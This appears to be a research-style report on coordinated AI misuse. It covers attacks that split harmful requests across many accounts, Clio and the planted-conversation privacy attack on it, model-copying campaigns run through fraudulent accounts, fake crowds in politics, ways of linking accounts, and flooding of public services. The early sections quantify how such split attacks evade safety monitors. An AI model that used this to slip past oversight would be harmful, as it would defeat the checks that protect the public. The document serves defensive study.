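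A defender can still stop the project, at a price. Blocking one necessary piece is enough, and the cheapest choice is the piece that the fewest harmless people want. But the defender can't tell which request for that piece is the attacker's, so to be sure of blocking it, the defender has to block them all. Let D be the number of matched benign requests lost by doing this for every harmful project on the defender's list. A defender willing to lose only B of them on average can toss a weighted coin and block the chosen pieces with probability B/D. The attacker then succeeds whenever the coin comes up the other way:

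attack success = max{0, 1 − B/D}

Sun and colleagues proved that no monitor can beat this, even one with unlimited computing power that knows exactly what each request provides. The proof assumes that the attacker tries once for each piece and that the attacker's requests look no different from the matched ones.

In the paper's balanced case, 91 projects need 365 pieces (called operations), and each piece has one matched benign request. Blocking one piece per project also blocks 91 matched benign requests, so D is 91.

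| Matched benign requests blocked, on average | Share of the 365 | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 3.65 | 1% | 96% |
| 45.5 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 91 | 24.9% | 0% |

These are shares of matched requests, which may be a small part of all traffic. If one in a thousand harmless requests is a match, blocking a quarter of those matches wrongly blocks 250 of every million harmless requests. Some providers might accept that, but the same people would be blocked repeatedly, such as programmers whose ordinary work resembles part of an attack. A realistic list would also contain far more than 91 projects, so more requests would match.

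A service can stop these attacks while blocking fewer harmless requests if accounts help distinguish attackers from harmless users. If the harmless people who want a certain piece are mostly regular customers and the attacker always uses a new account, the service can serve the regulars and block the newcomers. On the thousands of matched requests that Sun and colleagues collected, this reduced attack success to zero while blocking about 0.8 percent of them. When every harmless user also had a new account, the same protection required blocking 17.5 percent. Sun and colleagues also tried many random groupings of harmless users between these extremes. In the typical case, blocking up to 1 percent of matched requests left attack success at about 80 percent. Even when the service could recognize regular customers, attack success rose to 37 percent when the attacker could try each piece twice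 and 92 percent with 16 tries.

Sun and colleagues also tested ten policies, ranging from no defense to one that used an exact list of which request supplied which piece. They capped wrongful blocks at 1 percent of matched benign requests and 0.5 percent of unrelated ones. No policy stopped the attacks within both caps. In the main test, the best policy within the caps read each request along with a summary of related earlier ones, and 97.6 percent of attacks still succeeded. Three others lowered that to about 94 percent, but only by exceeding the cap for matched benign requests.

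The policy with the exact list stopped every attack when it pooled all accounts, but it also blocked 22 percent of matched benign requests. When it kept a separate count for each account, an attacker who used new accounts always succeeded. By comparison, a hypothetical monitor that could see who was combining the answers would stop every attack without wrongly blocking any requests. The monitors' main handicap is therefore missing information about who ends up with the answers, which a closer reading of the requests cannot provide.

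### When harmless users resemble attackers

One of the ten policies adapted the cross-account monitor, and it blocked nothing within the caps. The two papers make different assumptions, so this result does not necessarily contradict the success that Brown and colleagues report.

Brown and colleagues hid hacking campaigns among ordinary coding and web tasks. Few of the harmless users wanted the same things as the attackers, so a cluster of similar, fairly suspicious requests was good evidence of a single campaign, even when nothing but content connected the accounts. Sun and colleagues included harmless users who asked for exactly the same pieces of work as the attackers, so a cluster of similar requests showed only that many people wanted the same thing. Brown and colleagues also accepted more false alarms than Sun and colleagues did. Their monitor refused between 1.5 and 4.3 percent of harmless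 conversations in the settings above.

Which assumption fits better probably depends on the harm and the size of the service. A larger provider has more harmless users who want any given piece. Sun and colleagues varied the number of matched benign requests per attacker request, using tasks the monitors had not seen. With one benign request per attacker request, the best policy within the caps let about 40 percent of attacks succeed. With between 11 and 12, every policy within the caps let at least 99 percent succeed. A provider with a billion users should therefore expect cross-account monitoring to work poorly when the pieces are everyday programming help. Monitoring may work better when the pieces are unusual or the attacker keeps returning to the same target.

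Both teams created their own traffic, and Sun and colleagues used invented programming tasks. They note that public conversation datasets don't show who combines answers outside the service, so nobody outside the providers can say how closely real attackers resemble other users. They recommend adding something beyond the requests themselves, such as reliable links between accounts, a cost for opening new ones, or limits on the tools that a user can apply the answers to.

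### What comparing conversations costs in privacy

To monitor across accounts, a provider has to keep and compare what its users write, including what they say about their illnesses, debts and marriages. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a less intrusive tool that Anthropic uses to study how people use Claude without having staff read the conversations.

Clio has a model summarize each conversation and leave out private details. It groups similar summaries, drops any group with too few accounts or conversations, and has a model write a general description of each remaining group, again without private details. A final model removes any descriptions that reveal too much, and analysts see only the rest. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a billion would cost about half a million dollars at the same price.

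Clio can reveal coordination that no single conversation shows. Anthropic used it to find and ban a network of automated accounts using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. But the rule that drops small groups, which protects people such as four patients with a rare disease, also protects a lone attacker with four accounts. Clio is also too slow for live defense, because it sorts conversations in batches after the fact. And bans apply to particular accounts, whereas Anthropic promises in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* that the tool reports broad patterns, "never analyzing any specific individual or customer's behavior". The live monitor has to judge individual requests, so it can't offer the same protection.

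Even general descriptions can leak private information. In *Cliopatra*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed that an outsider can make a system like Clio reveal facts from someone else's conversation by planting conversations among those it analyzes. They ran their own copy of Clio on made-up medical chats mixed with a thousand real ones from a public collection. When they used Claude models and knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, they identified the person's disease in 39 percent of cases, compared with 22 percent for an educated guess.

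Larger samples protected people better. In a stricter version of the test, where the attacker knew five symptoms but answered only when certain, the attack worked on 26 percent of people when the sample had 1,000 chats and on 2 percent when it had 100,000, but every answer the attacker gave was correct. Clio's last check, a model that looks for private details, flagged none of the 163 descriptions that had revealed a disease and gave more than half of them its top privacy rating.

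The question became more pressing in 2026, when Anthropic let outside researchers design their own studies of Claude conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says that three research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations through Clio, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights. Anthropic published the resulting descriptions, and it passes any that show misuse to its safety staff. Its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) says that privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published material and failed.

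Anthropic considers planted conversations possible but impractical, because an outsider would not know when a study was collecting data, and the random sample would include few of the planted conversations. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance, and that the Imperial audit did not consider such people. Anthropic's argument is weaker if the attacker doesn't care whose secrets come out, but strong if the attacker is after one particular person, because that person's own conversation would also have to be in the sample, and planting others doesn't make that more likely.

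A mathematical guarantee would not depend on guessing what attackers will bother to do. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built a version of Clio with differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can affect what the system publishes. For any possible result,

P(result with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

and the same holds with the two cases swapped. The smaller ε and δ are, the less anyone can learn about a single conversation. Urania adds random noise to the cluster centers, the cluster sizes and the counts of keywords, and the model that writes the summaries sees only the keywords.

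The noise makes the attack less reliable, but it also makes the summaries less detailed. With ε at 25, the share of the attack's answers that were correct fell from 100 percent to 48 percent for Claude models. The formal guarantee at that setting is almost meaningless, since e^25 is about 72 billion, but a smaller ε would make the summaries even vaguer. The guarantee also covers a single conversation rather than a person. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) points out that someone with many conversations can influence several stages of such a system.

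A stronger guarantee could cover everything a person writes, so that the published summaries would look nearly the same whether or not that person had used the service. But this would also hide a lone attacker. To catch one, a provider would still have to examine individual conversations, including those of harmless people who asked for the same things.

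## One actor posing as many users, and many users acting together

Suppose 5,000 accounts send a city council nearly the same objection to a new parking fee on the same evening. The council might not be able to tell from its mail log whether one delivery company is running 5,000 agents or the agents of 5,000 drivers picked up the same template from a neighborhood group.

A crowd is false if one actor controls all of its accounts, which security researchers call Sybil accounts. A true crowd is many people who agree to act together or who follow the same prompt. The council should treat the delivery company's messages as one opinion and the drivers' messages as 5,000. A monitor that looks for similar requests across accounts will detect both kinds of crowd.

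### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

AI companies are behind some of the best-documented cases of one actor posing as many users. Their aim is distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Companies routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic forbids outsiders to distill Claude and does not sell access to it in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported that three Chinese labs had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

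The labs used proxy services, which are resellers that open accounts in bulk and spread their customers' traffic across those accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account. Anthropic does not say how long the campaigns lasted, but 670 exchanges would be 22 a day over one month, or 7 a day over three. A programmer might send that many in a morning. A cap of 100 exchanges a day would not have restricted an account sending at either rate, and 24,000 accounts working at the cap could have collected all 16 million in a week.

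The requests looked ordinary too. In one typical prompt, the sender asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and base its findings on real data. Anthropic noticed the campaign because it received tens of thousands of variations on such a prompt from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic named seven labs and described a much larger campaign, in which operators affiliated with Alibaba drew over 151 million exchanges from Claude between May and July. For four of the campaigns, the report gives enough detail to work out how busy an average account was.

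| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 day | about 850 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 days | about 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed customers | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | about 6 |

At Alibaba's peak, an average account sent a request every 100 seconds, day and night. No person sends requests that often, but a coding agent can, because it may send a new one after every tool call. Heavy use is becoming a weaker sign of fraud as more people use agents.

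Moonshot's accounts were quiet and carried requests from real people. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly passed its own customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as coming from its model Kimi, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. One actor controlled the accounts, but many people wrote the prompts without knowing where they went, so a monitor reading the prompts would have found ordinary people with ordinary tasks.

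After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organization so that it can remove them together. It also runs classifiers to detect attempts at copying, and it can demand proof of identity when an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes copied answers less useful for training. These measures don't reach labs that buy transcripts from resellers, as SenseTime did.

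Outsiders can't check Anthropic's logs, so the case against a particular lab depends mostly on Anthropic's own account. Anthropic competes with these labs and campaigns for limits on chip exports to China.

### Fake crowds in public debate

Copying a model takes many answers, and one actor can collect them by posing as many users. In politics, an actor does this to make a view look popular. Readers treat each comment as a different person's opinion, so if 60 of 100 comments favor a plan, they assume that most people like it. If one person wrote 45 of those 60 comments, only 16 people favored the plan and 40 opposed it.

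*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms. Older networks of fake accounts were easy to spot because they repeated the same text on a schedule, whereas agents can each use different slang and post at different hours.

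The evidence that such crowds change minds is weak. Schroeder and colleagues themselves cite Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, in which 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. But they argue that AI removes the limits on cost and speed that held back human operators. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a later paper on Mali and Ethiopia, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) found no clear evidence that anyone yet runs fully autonomous swarms at scale. They expect operations that mix people and AI to come first. DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains an open question.

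Most of the recent fake crowds that Anthropic caught had few real readers. Anthropic grades them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (one community on one platform) to Category Six. In Kenya, one person had Claude write batches of exactly 50 tweets meant to look spontaneous, many praising a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The tweets stayed in Category One. A Turkish company's platform for swaying Malaysian voters managed about a thousand fake X accounts and reached Category Two. A French advertising agency's operation also reached Category Two, with about 70 fake news sites and more than 250 fake commenters. The agency backed different political sides depending on who was paying. Anthropic sees these operations while people are still building them, so some might have grown if it had not stepped in.

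An operation that spread further relied on real people. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian group that ran a research center in Latin America through an invented woman named Mia Clark. The center's employees apparently did not know whom they worked for. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated this operation Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level, although the group used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to its superiors. OpenAI's report also covered an Iranian operation in which seven invented journalists produced nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

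Fake crowds can also target moderators. Particle.news' *OpenAI Details Chinese State-Linked AI Operation Targeting Dissidents and Foreign Officials* summarizes an operation with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, whose operators coordinated false abuse reports to get other people's accounts banned. This can work on any platform that assumes many complaints come from many people.

### How agents help real crowds organize

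The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups often fail to organize when each member has little to gain, because every member would rather leave the work to others. Suppose a phone company wrongly charges 20,000 customers $30 each. Together they lose $600,000, but a customer who would need three hours to recover $30 will probably give up.

An agent could cut the three hours to two minutes. It can search forums for other customers with the same charge. Once one customer's agent works out which form to file and which rule to cite, it can save the method as a skill, a file of instructions that other agents can load. Agents can also help customers act at the same time. Each customer could tell an agent to cancel the contract if 10,000 others have promised to do the same, so nobody has to go first.

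People already organize on this scale without agents. The delivery company DoorDash had a contract that stopped couriers from suing as a group and sent each dispute to private arbitration. A law firm then found thousands of couriers, prepared similar papers for all of them and filed their individual claims at the same time, which is the kind of work that agents make easier. In February 2020 a federal judge ordered DoorDash to arbitrate 5,010 of the claims, at a filing fee of $1,900 each, or about $9.5 million.

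In January 2021, small investors encouraged one another on Reddit to buy shares in the retailer GameStop. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that the number of accounts trading the stock on a given day rose from under 10,000 to nearly 900,000 within the month. The crowd was made up of real people, and many who bought near the peak lost money.

A provider that treated all coordination as suspicious would block activity that the law protects. American labor law protects workers who act together over their pay, and the US Constitution protects the right to petition the government. Parties in Ghana and Nigeria have used WhatsApp in election campaigns, and opposition supporters in Zimbabwe have used it to organize, as Schroeder and colleagues point out in the paper on Africa. Large companies and trade associations already pay staff to organize, so making it cheaper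 helps scattered people most. Even according to the paper that warns of swarms, personal AI could help people who lack time or fluency take part in politics, provided that they disclose it and impersonate nobody.

A crowd of real users can still do harm. A thousand people can harass someone, and competing sellers are not allowed to fix prices, whether they agree in person or through their agents. An agent may also act on consent that is old or vague. A user who told an agent in spring to "support cycling" may not know which letters it signed in autumn, so those letters are weak evidence of what the user thinks, even though they come from a real person.

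### How investigators link accounts

Investigators look for shared payment methods or infrastructure, synchronized timing and repeated structure. DeepSeek's accounts showed all three, with the same payment methods, coordinated timing and identical traffic patterns. The French agency hosted its 70 supposedly independent news sites on one setup, and one day they published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. The Kenyan operator also sold tweets to shops, using the same template and putting a link in every fifth post.

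SynchroTrap, a system that Facebook used in the 2010s, automated the search for synchronized accounts. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, designed it around the observation that malicious accounts tend to act in loose synchrony. Two actions match if they involve the same object, such as a page or a network address, at about the same time. For each pair of accounts, the system computes

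similarity = matching actions / all distinct actions by either account

It then groups accounts whose similarity stays high. Suppose two fake accounts each like 20 pages in a week, and 15 of the likes match. Their similarity is 15 / (20 + 20 − 15), or 0.6. Two drivers who both wrote to the council that week, and each did 19 other things with none in common, score 1/39, or about 0.03. In one month at Facebook and Instagram, the system uncovered more than two million malicious accounts.

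The drivers are safe because one shared evening is a small part of what they do online. They would be less safe if their agents followed a shared skill every day, or if they had opened accounts just to send the objection. Accounts that have done nothing except send the same objection have a similarity of 1 to each other.

Campaigns that copy a model often show the opposite pattern, because their accounts take turns. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, studied the dispatcher, the piece of software that decides which account sends the next request. Picture eight programs sharing 40 accounts. Each program sends a request, waits for the full answer, and sends its next request through another account. At most eight requests are ever in progress, and the total hardly changes, because when one account falls idle another soon becomes busy. Khilar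 measures this with a ratio:

R = variance of the total number of requests in progress / sum of the variances for each account

For independent users R is 1, because their ups and downs are unrelated. If programs that are busy a fraction p of the time pick at random among M accounts,

R = (1 − p) / (1 − p/M)

With 40 accounts and programs that are busy 80 percent of the time, R is about 0.2. When people react to the same news, their accounts are busy at the same moments and R rises above 1. A low R therefore suggests shared machinery, which 5,000 drivers with separate agents would not have. A high R is harder to interpret because it may also come from a single program. Khilar found 16 accounts that were busy at the same moments and had each made exactly 273 requests in an hour, probably because one program was comparing the answers of 16 models.

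Khilar tested a detection method by planting simulated campaigns in real logs from a public AI service with between 1,600 and 3,100 active accounts per hour. The method worked well when it started from accounts that investigators already suspected. Given a fifth of a campaign's accounts, it needed 20 minutes of traffic to rank the rest. For four of the planted groups, a random member outranked a random unrelated account at least 94 percent of the time. Without suspected accounts to start from, the method failed to find the planted rotating accounts, but it did find 46 real accounts that had each started between 189 and 192 requests in an hour, which is far too even to be chance. Khilar could not tell who ran these accounts or whether they were doing anything wrong.

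An honest company that spread its work over ten accounts looked exactly like a campaign in these tests. If such honest setups outnumber campaigns ten to one, only about 9 percent of the alarms from a search that starts without a suspect account will be correct. Khilar therefore recommends starting from an account that another method has flagged for copying, using timing to find the other accounts, and leaving the decision to a person.

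### When a real crowd looks fake

In May 2017 the comedian John Oliver urged viewers to write to the US Federal Communications Commission about net neutrality, the principle that internet companies should treat all traffic alike. The agency's comment system failed, and the agency blamed a deliberate attack. In 2018 its inspector general found no evidence of an attack and attributed the surge in traffic largely to Oliver's viewers.

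In 2021 the New York attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments sent to the same agency were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced 8.5 million of them, mostly by using real people's names without their consent. A 19-year-old student on the other side of the debate had submitted over 7.7 million under invented names. The agency had mistaken a crowd of real people for an attack while accepting millions of comments from a handful of actors.

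Each of the usual signs has an innocent explanation:

| Sign | In a false crowd | In a true crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Shared payment | One budget covers every account | A union pays for its members' accounts |
| Shared network address | One proxy carries the traffic | Students use the same campus network |
| Same moment | One program sets the schedule | Everyone faces the same deadline |
| Same wording | One prompt produces every message | Supporters share a template |
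| New accounts | The operator replaces banned ones | People sign up for the cause |

Several signs together aren't much better evidence than one if they have the same cause, and a union drive could easily show all five. It is more useful to check whether the accounts are used independently. The drivers' accounts would have years of unrelated activity, and some drivers would edit the template, change their minds or ask to withdraw. Accounts with no activity outside the group deserve more suspicion, although a single operator's accounts can also carry varied activity, as they did with Moonshot's relayed customers.

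The council can also check a random sample of senders by phone. Suppose it calls 60 of them and all 60 confirm their objection. If 5 percent of the senders were fake, the chance of this would be 0.95^60, or about 5 percent, so 60 confirmations are reasonable evidence that at least 95 percent of the senders are real. The same number of calls is enough whether there are 5,000 senders or five million. The council has to use phone numbers from its own records, because an operator who supplied the numbers could have an AI voice answer. An unanswered call proves little, since some real drivers won't pick up.

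Even a call can't show who is behind a campaign. Kenyan agencies often pay real influencers to push a message, and the staff of the Russian research center were also real people. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes fake personas, posing as Americans and Chinese immigrants, that encouraged an influencer's criticism of the United States. A service that wants to count opinions may also need to know who paid for them. An honest organizer can usually disclose who paid, name the group and publish the template, but a false crowd loses most of its value if its operator discloses the same things.

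Whoever decides whether a crowd is genuine may have a stake in the answer. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues want platforms to look for suspicious coordination rather than judge whether posts are true, but they also warn that governments could enforce such rules selectively and that people could discredit opponents by calling them bots. They expect attackers to train swarms to imitate real grassroots movements, which would make people more likely to mistake fake movements for real ones and real ones for fake. The Ethiopian state organizes online campaigns of its own, so if it had the power to label crowds as fake, it would be judging its critics. When the only evidence is similar timing and wording, asking senders to confirm their messages is safer than deleting the messages.

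### Sharing evidence between providers

One actor posing as many users can spread across several AI companies as easily as across several accounts. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after a tip from OpenAI, which had noticed a repeat offender on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that Anthropic has also helped OpenAI, whose staff used Anthropic's account of one influence operation to link that operation to an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before.

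A network of dating apps shows how little of an operation one AI provider may see. Claude played invented women and men in about 2.36 million messages over two weeks. Another company's model suggested replies for hired workers, and an image model made the pictures. The workers also made the live video calls that an AI persona could not. Users saw about three AI personas for every real person. Claude's instructions read like those of an ordinary companion app, and nothing in a single conversation revealed that the apps charged people to talk to partners who did not exist. Anthropic shared its findings with the other labs.

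Companies mostly share indicators, such as web domains, network addresses and account names. Some are much better evidence of common control than others. Anthropic published an identifier that tied the French agency's whole network of fake news sites to one hosting account, which is direct evidence, unlike a list of accounts that sent the same letter. If one provider mistook the 5,000 drivers for one actor posing as many users and shared only their names, the drivers could lose their agents at several companies at once. Those companies would have no way to find the mistake unless they also received the evidence the provider had relied on.

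## Well-meaning users who together overwhelm a shared service

If 5,000 drivers each send a city council one letter objecting to a parking fee, the council still has to read 5,000 letters, even if it confirms that every driver is real and does object. Researchers call this flooding, a surge in the number or complexity of requests that AI makes easy to produce and that strains the service receiving them.

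### Why cheaper requests mean more requests

People tend to file a claim when they expect the gain to outweigh the money, time and trouble of filing. An agent can make a small claim worth filing, but it doesn't reduce the work of answering it. If agents claim refunds for passengers on late trains, the railway may still need ten minutes of staff time to check each claim, and the passengers don't pay for that time.

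A person with a legal claim can also hire a lawyer. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, model someone who can hire a lawyer, file alone or drop the matter, and who picks the option with the highest expected payoff. Let v be the value of winning, π_L and π_S the chances of winning with and without a lawyer, p the lawyer's price, and d the cost of drafting the papers alone. If AI removes a share a of the drafting cost, the person files alone when v lies between

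(1 − a)d / π_S and (p − (1 − a)d) / (π_L − π_S)

Suppose a lawyer costs $5,000 and wins 60 percent of the time, a person filing alone wins 30 percent of the time, and drafting takes $1,500 worth of effort. Without AI, people file alone over claims worth between $5,000 and about $11,700. If AI removes 80 percent of the drafting effort, that range widens to between $1,000 and about $15,700. People with claims between about $11,700 and $15,700 used to hire lawyers, so the court already handled their cases. People with claims between $1,000 and $5,000 used to give up, so their cases are new work for the court.

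### What a small surge does to a queue

Imagine an office that can handle 100 cases a day. In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random, some take longer than others, and staff deal with them in order. The mean time a case spends in the office, including the wait, is

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

| Arrivals per day | Mean time in the office | Cases in the office |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 days | 4 on average |
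| 95 | 0.2 days | 19 on average |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 on average |
| 105 | Keeps growing | 5 more every day |

From the first row to the second, arrivals rise by less than a fifth but the mean time quadruples, because it depends on spare capacity, which falls from 20 cases a day to 5.

At 105 arrivals a day the formula no longer applies, because the backlog keeps growing. After 250 working days, 1,250 cases are waiting, and a new case waits two and a half working weeks. If arrivals then fell back to 95 a day, the office would need another 250 working days to clear the backlog.

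Longer requests have a similar effect because they reduce capacity. If every case takes 20 percent longer, the office can handle only 83 a day. With 80 arrivals a day, the mean time rises from 0.05 to 0.3 days, and with 95 the office falls behind by about 12 cases a day.

### Eighty-four surges in government services

In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) looked for such surges in 12 countries. A language model with web search listed 2,288 services that might be affected, in 13 areas such as benefits, tax and courts. A person removed a few, and models researched the rest and reviewed the results. A person then checked every recommendation to keep or drop a case. To qualify, a case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier to submit, evidence that demand had changed, and a government body or reputable outside source that attributed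 the change to AI. Eighty-four cases in 11 jurisdictions met all three conditions.

The number of requests rose in 60 percent of the cases, their complexity rose in 90 percent, and both rose in half. Schmitz and colleagues attributed 87 percent of the cases to the ease of generating text with AI. People had a chatbot write a complaint or a legal claim and then handled the rest of the process themselves. The researchers saw no clear sign yet of agents working through government websites on their own. In 69 percent of the cases, officials said that AI was involved, and in the rest only outside sources said so.

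Schmitz and colleagues state that their design supports no causal claim. They collected only positive cases, so the dataset can't show how common flooding is. Only 25 cases have yearly figures, and some surges began before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The high share of complex requests may also reflect what officials can notice. A 40-page letter that cites foreign case law looks like a chatbot wrote it, but officials can't tell from a neatly completed online form whether a chatbot filled it in.

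Schmitz and colleagues list factors that make a service more likely to be flooded. Some concern the agents, such as how capable they are and how many people can afford them. The others are whether software can get through the service's website, how much effort a request used to take, and how much a successful one is worth. The damage then depends on how much extra work the service can absorb, whether the law requires it to answer every request, and whether its budget assumes that many people never apply. By these criteria, courts and tax offices are the most exposed in the near term, because they can pay out large sums and their complicated procedures have kept many people away.

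The strain has been moderate so far. Schmitz and colleagues found overworked staff and calls for bigger budgets, but less disruption than earlier mass-comment campaigns caused, and they think an acute breakdown is unlikely. Their paper appeared in August 2026, a few weeks before Muse and Dots, so it covers a period when a person still had to decide to complain, open a chatbot and send the result. An agent that notices a rise in an internet bill and offers to dispute it removes most of those steps.

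### Complaints and lawsuits

Complaints to some agencies have risen steeply, according to figures in a Ukrainian news report, *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами* (Сизов, 2026). Complaints to the UK's Housing Ombudsman, which handles disputes between tenants and social landlords, rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025. Complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau grew fivefold over the same period.

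Both rises have other possible causes. In October 2022, the UK dropped a rule that tenants had to go through a politician or tenant panel, or wait eight weeks, before taking a complaint to the ombudsman. The government also ran advertisements encouraging social tenants to complain. Most complaints to the US bureau concern credit reports, and credit-repair firms were sending such complaints in bulk before chatbots existed.

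Elsewhere in Britain, the length of submissions seems to be a bigger problem than their number. 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Guardian, says Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom-of-information requests in 2025–26, only 5 percent above its previous peak. But an association of local government lawyers says most complaints are now ten times as long as before, and the longest known one runs to about 200 pages.

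The number of requests could still rise quickly. If agents led one in a thousand of London's roughly nine million residents to make one extra request a year, Transport for London would receive 9,000 more, bringing its annual total to nearly three times the record.

The best evidence comes from US federal courts, which record whether each party has a lawyer. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For two decades, about 11 percent of cases involved someone without a lawyer. The share rose to 14.5 percent in fiscal 2024 and 16.8 percent in fiscal 2025, and the yearly number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 to 41,490. *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (eDiscovery Today, 2026) counts 29,323 for 2026 as of May. Filings by people with lawyers stayed roughly flat, which suggests that many of the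 new plaintiffs would otherwise not have sued.

The rise came mostly in areas such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened. Patent and securities cases, which require expertise over months or years, hardly changed. Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints. It found AI-written text in 1 percent of complaints from 2023 and 18 percent from early 2026, and it flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before the AI period.

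These cases take about as long to finish as before, but they generate more work. By mid-2025, a case without a lawyer produced an average of 23.3 docket entries (such as motions, responses and orders) in its first 180 days, up from 16.9. Because there were also more such cases, the total number of these entries per court rose 158 percent. Courts can't hire more judges in response, because only Congress can create federal judgeships.

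Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy overlooked other explanations, such as rising household debt and the retreat of federal agencies that used to sue on behalf of ordinary people. Debt fits the data poorly, because people who fall behind on their debts usually get sued, yet the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly while the number of plaintiffs without lawyers nearly doubled. The agencies' retreat may have contributed to the jump in 2025, but it came after the share had reached 14.5 percent. Georgetown Law's doubts about AI detectors are better founded, since nobody has tested them well on legal writing, but the filing counts don't depend on the detector.

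Zhang and colleagues tried to rule out some other causes by comparing these cases with petitions from prisoners, who use the same courts but have much less access to chatbots. Across 89 federal districts, self-representation outside prison rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoner petitions by fiscal 2025, or 5.7 points after adjusting for an earlier upward trend. The comparison controls for causes that affect everyone who uses a court, but not for those that affect only people outside prison, such as the cost of living. The researchers work for a company that publishes tests of legal AI, though the court figures don't depend on those tests.

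Germany's social courts hear disputes over pensions and benefits. According to Schmitz and colleagues, some of these courts attribute a 55 percent rise in caseload in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims, and some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. Benefit claimants pay no court fee there, so the effort of writing a claim was one of the few things that discouraged people from suing.

### Software projects and websites

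A small team maintains curl, a free tool for transferring data that runs in cars, phones and televisions, with perhaps thirty billion installations. The team used to pay people for reporting security flaws, through a program called a bug bounty. During 2025, people hoping to be paid sent the team many AI-written reports about flaws that did not exist.

The project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, tried several remedies. LWN reports that he asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. He also shamed some in public, which helped only a little. At the start of February 2026, curl ended the bounty.

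The false reports nearly disappeared that spring, but the workload grew. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, even though curl no longer paid for them, and that most were now accurate. About 15 or 16 percent described a confirmed vulnerability, and many others an ordinary bug. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. In May, he wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and that the backlog would grow unless the team handled reports about as fast as they arrived. By October, curl had a stretch of about ten reports a day.

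Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, rejects the common advice that the team ignore anything written by AI, because a real vulnerability endangers users no matter who or what found it. He adds that all of the hundreds of reports from the preceding few months had involved AI to some extent, so ignoring every report that involved AI would have meant ignoring all of them.

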